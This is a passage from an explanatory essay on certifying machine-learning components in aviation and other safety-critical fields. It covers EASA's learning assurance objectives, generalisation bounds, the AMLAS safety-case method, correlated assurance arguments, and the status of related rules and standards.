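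Some replies question whether people need to understand the model at all. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on drugs whose mechanism nobody understood, and that careful testing matters more than explanation. This is reasonable where a trial resembles later use, but the COVID-19 classifiers show that good test results may not hold at another hospital. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments on apartment prices in which people who could see how a simple model worked were less able to notice its large mistakes, perhaps because the details distracted them. A readable model therefore helps only if someone has the time and skill to check it, as Caruana's doctors did.

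Images are a harder case for Rudin's claim. The loss of accuracy can be small if people can name the relevant parts, as they can for birds and knees. Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues built a network that compares parts of a bird with parts of training photographs, and it lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. But Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models with automatically generated concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes the limit on this trade-off to the choice of concepts. Even a successful concept model is only partly readable, since a doctor can follow the step from bone spurs to a diagnosis, but an ordinary deep network still finds the spurs in the pixels.

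Readable language models are currently less capable than unrestricted ones. The most readable so far complete short programs and children's stories, so a developer who wants a capable assistant cannot use one. A hospital that estimates risk from twenty measurements, however, can choose a readable model and may lose no performance.

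## What European aviation rules accept as evidence

Restricting what a network can learn often reduces its accuracy too much, so a developer may need a regulator to accept other evidence. EASA's proposed rules for aviation require evidence about the data, the training and the finished network, but do not require developers to constrain learning. The rules do require the network to stop learning before it enters service and, for now, bar it from performing the most critical functions.

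### Learning assurance

Much of the assurance for conventional airborne software comes from tracing requirements to code, but this tracing does not work for learned weights. In March 2024, EASA set out a replacement called learning assurance in Concept Paper Issue 2, its guidance for machine learning that assists people or works under their supervision. Learning assurance is planned, systematic work to justify confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting system must meet its requirements, be robust and generalise to new inputs.

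Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They break requirements down into a detailed design on the left, then verify each level on the way up the right. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. It first developed this cycle in its joint report on learning assurance for neural networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describes the later steps. The table combines their account with EASA's text.

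| Subject | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Safety, security and performance requirements for the learned component, and the conditions it must handle |
| Data | Evidence of origin, accuracy, correct labels, completeness and protection from corruption |
| Training | A record of the tools, data and training runs that produced each version |
| Trained network | Results on independent data, limits on the error to expect from new inputs, and evidence of robustness |
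| Deployed network | Evidence that converting the network for the aircraft's computer has not made it worse |

The data requirements depend on the operational design domain, which the developer must describe with measurable parameters. For a camera, these can include brightness, contrast and the blur caused by vibration. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about EASA's newest draft, reports that EASA calls this description a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can show that an output occurred under the declared conditions, though not which requirement led to it. This link is much weaker than a trace, because a network can still give a wrong answer under those conditions.

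Covering the conditions also takes a lot of data. If a developer divides each of five parameters into four ranges, there are 1,024 combinations. By the 3/n rule, the network has to classify about 300 images without an error to support a 1% limit on the error rate for one combination, so all of them together need about 307,000 images. The developer can leave out impossible combinations, since EASA lets the range of one parameter depend on another. But a list of parameters will not include a difference that nobody thought of, such as an unusual paint scheme on the other aircraft.

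EASA also wants the training and test data to be independent, although it may let developers of less critical components use some of the same data for both. Sharing data makes the network look more accurate than it is. If a tenth of the test images come from the training set and the network has memorised them, a 5% error rate on new images will be measured as 4.5%.

### Limits on the error from new inputs

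One of EASA's objectives, LM-04, calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network may do on new inputs than on the inputs used to measure it. Let E be the true error rate and Ê the rate measured on n independent test images that played no part in training. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

E ≤ Ê + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For 10,000 images and a δ of 5%, the second term is 0.012 regardless of the network's size, so the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one.

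It matters a great deal if the developer measures the error on the training images, because training picked the network for doing well on them. The bound then has to allow for the number N of different networks that training could have picked:

E ≤ Ê + √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With 50,000 training images, the second term is about 14.9, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If engineers restricted training to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ networks, the term would fall to 0.083. Researchers have found better bounds than this simple count gives, but the calculation shows why constrained learning can make theoretical evidence easier to obtain.

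A developer with enough fresh test images does not need that advantage. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers will typically combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis, so LM-04 gives them some reason to constrain learning but does not require it. Both formulas also assume that the images come from the same conditions that the network will meet in service.

### Robustness, formal methods and explanations

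EASA wants confidence that a network is "robust in all foreseeable conditions". A robustness certificate can support part of that claim, such as resistance to slight sensor noise. But foreseeable conditions for an aircraft also include rain on the lens and a low sun, which certificates can't cover, so the network needs tests in those conditions.

EASA's approach does not depend on formal methods, which is realistic because few properties of a camera network can be stated formally. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe these methods, along with run-time monitors and automatically generated test data, as "being explored as acceptable means of compliance". A developer could still offer proofs like those for the collision-avoidance networks.

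EASA defines explainability as the "capability to provide the human with understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results. It wants different explanations for different people. A pilot needs to know quickly how far to rely on an output, while developers, certifiers and accident investigators need to find out what went wrong inside the system.

The guidance comes closest to requiring a restricted design when it deals with explainability. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers may choose a more interpretable architecture, or they may keep an ordinary network and use heatmaps or extract rules from it. Given the experience with X-ray classifiers, a certifier should not accept sensible-looking heatmaps as a substitute for a readable model.

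EASA recognises that developers may be unable to explain a network fully. In that case, it expects extra measures to reduce the remaining risk, which could include a monitor or a limit on how the system is used. An unexplained network can therefore be acceptable if the aircraft is safe enough without the explanation.

The harder problem for developers is showing that they have met these objectives. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, notes that several areas still need research to find practicable methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that no regulatory guidelines yet exist on the tools and methods for meeting the objectives. For example, a developer may know that it has to provide a generalisation bound but not know which one EASA will accept.

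### Fixed networks and a limit on criticality

EASA will initially accept only networks that finish learning before they enter service and stay fixed while in use. Engineers record data in flight and look for model drift, a gradual change in conditions that makes the training data outdated. If they find it, they can retrain the network on the ground, but only a tested and approved version may replace the old one.

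EASA's initial position would rule out Kurd and Kelly's engine controller in its intended use, even though the controller rejected every adjustment that broke a safety limit, because the position makes no exception for a network whose learning is provably bounded. This is cautious, but it simplifies approval considerably, because certifiers can examine one fixed network instead of every network it might become.

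The other restriction depends on how serious a failure would be. For supervised learning, in which every training example has a label, EASA will initially accept nothing above level C, the level for major failures. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. One reason it gives is that methods for generalisation bounds are immature. The traffic detector would normally be at level B because its failures are hazardous, so it falls outside these limits.

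According to mefby, the newest draft would let a system qualify for an assurance level one step lower if it makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide, and the concession would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. If the limit stayed at level C, a detector that would otherwise need level B could become eligible. The concession has some merit, since a system that detects gliders no other equipment can may prevent more accidents than it causes. But the developer would have to estimate the overall benefit before the system has much service experience.

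American regulators have started with individual products instead of general objectives. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a calculation that needed much more computing power. Collins and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deliberately chose a function at level D for the first attempt. They agreed on what evidence would show compliance, including test results and descriptions of the data and training, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved document. The FAA also plans to begin with networks that no longer learn.

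### Where the rules stand

Concept Paper Issue 2 is guidance, but until binding rules exist, EASA can use it as the basis for special conditions on individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

EASA wrote its first draft rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act and intends them to maintain the current level of safety. The NPA sets general specifications for trustworthy AI. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply these to particular parts of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the second proposal was still to come.

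EASA has since released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, and extends the guidance to systems that operate without a person present. Reinforcement learning can take place entirely in a simulator, so including it does not mean that EASA will allow networks to learn in flight.

Industry is writing its own standard in parallel, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers fixed networks trained by supervised learning, up to level C. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. Publication was then planned for June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the end of that year.

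| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Published guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Comments closed in March 2026, with EASA's responses still pending in September |
| Proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| Second rule proposal | Planned for 2026 | Not yet published in September 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Target of 31 December 2026 | Draft |

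A performance threshold is a good safety requirement only if the tests expose shortcuts like those the COVID-19 classifiers used. The industry committee's slides therefore oversimplify when they state that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds" and with accepting a certain amount of error, although this view fits a standard built on measurable requirements.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

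In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns against treating the parts of its framework as separate checklists. Someone has to explain how the data records, test results and proofs together support a claim about the aircraft. The best-known method for doing this is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, shown here for a car that must brake for pedestrians:

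1. Scoping: engineers work out what the whole car must do to be safe and which part of that depends on the network, such as detecting pedestrians 50 metres ahead.
2. Requirements: they turn this into measurable targets for the network, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians, and justify the figures.
3. Data: they show that the images suit those targets, for example by including children and people partly hidden by parked cars.
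4. Learning: they justify the type of network and the way they trained it, and check the result on their own test images.
5. Verification: they test the network on images that its developers have not seen.
6. Deployment: they show that the network still meets its targets in the car, and that the car can tolerate the remaining errors.

Each stage produces a claim, the reasons for it and the evidence, which become part of the safety case. If the network misses too many children in stage 5, the engineers may have to collect more images and repeat the later stages. As in EASA's guidance, they may restrict the network to help justify the design in stage 4, but they don't have to.

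The conclusion depends on every stage, so a mistake in any of them can undermine it. For example, good test results in stage 5 cannot make up for a wrong target in stage 2. If engineers are 95% confident in each stage and the possible mistakes are independent, their confidence that all six are sound is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

### Why two arguments may be little better than one

Engineers can increase their confidence in a claim by supporting it with two arguments. For the pedestrian detector, one might use ordinary test results and the other a robustness analysis. If each argument independently has a 10% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1%.

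Now suppose that both use the same test images, and that there is an 8% chance that these images do not represent real traffic. In that case, neither argument is sound. If the images are representative, each argument still has a 2% chance of failing for a reason of its own. The chance that a single argument is unsound is

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02 = 0.098

This is almost the same as before. But the chance that both are unsound is

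0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02² = 0.080

The second argument reduces the doubt from 9.8% to 8.0%, rather than to about 1%. More arguments based on the same images could never reduce it below 8%. New images from another city would help more than further analysis of the old ones.

A robustness certificate comes from a mathematical proof and a conformal margin comes from ranked errors, so it is easy to overlook that both may depend on the same labelled images. If the people who labelled those images consistently missed distant pedestrians, the proofs, margins and accuracy figures could all look good despite the missing labels.

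Bev Littlewood and David Wright analysed such combined arguments mathematically in 2007. In one plausible example, adding a second argument cut the doubt to a third. In other cases, a second argument that entirely supported the claim lowered confidence in it. This can happen when the evidence is suspiciously good. If a detector makes no errors on 100,000 difficult images, an assessor may suspect that the labels came from the detector itself. Littlewood and Wright did not establish how often this happens with real systems, but their result is a good reason to examine what the arguments have in common before counting them.

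### Standards for cars and industrial equipment

Other industries have reached a similar position on learning. In the approach described by ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, developers check whether existing safety standards are enough for a given AI technology. If not, they look for additional methods to fill the gap, though for some technologies no adequate set may exist. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC 22440, was still a draft in June 2026, according to slides by ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

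ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, came out in December 2024. It extends the existing car standards, which deal with faulty parts and with functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken. Manufacturers have to derive safety requirements for the AI, manage its data, build an assurance argument and keep checking the system in use. The specification is similar to AMLAS and also allows manufacturers to use an unconstrained network if the assurance argument is good enough.

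### Whether process evidence is enough

Much of the evidence in all these documents concerns how developers built the network. A developer could document every image and every training run and still produce a detector that misses white helicopters against snow. Critics of conventional software standards made the same objection. John McDermid argued in 2001 that those standards required more elaborate processes for more critical software, with little evidence that the processes achieved the required failure rates.

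Learning assurance also requires tests of the trained and deployed network, and the process evidence helps people judge those tests. An error rate of 1% means little if the developers trained the network on the test images, and an assessor could not easily discover this by looking at the network. Records of where the images came from and who had access to them can show whether this happened.

Supporters can also point out that airliners have flown safely for decades with software approved largely because of how it was developed. That record does not automatically apply to learned components, because engineers do not decide their details themselves. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a method with no track record has only a 50% chance of succeeding the first time. EASA excludes the highest levels partly because, as it acknowledges, it has limited experience of its guidance in operation.

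EASA plans to revisit those limits as experience grows, but that experience will build up slowly from less critical functions. Regulators usually want hazardous failures to occur less than once in ten million hours. Showing that for one network through service experience alone would take about 30 million hours without a failure.
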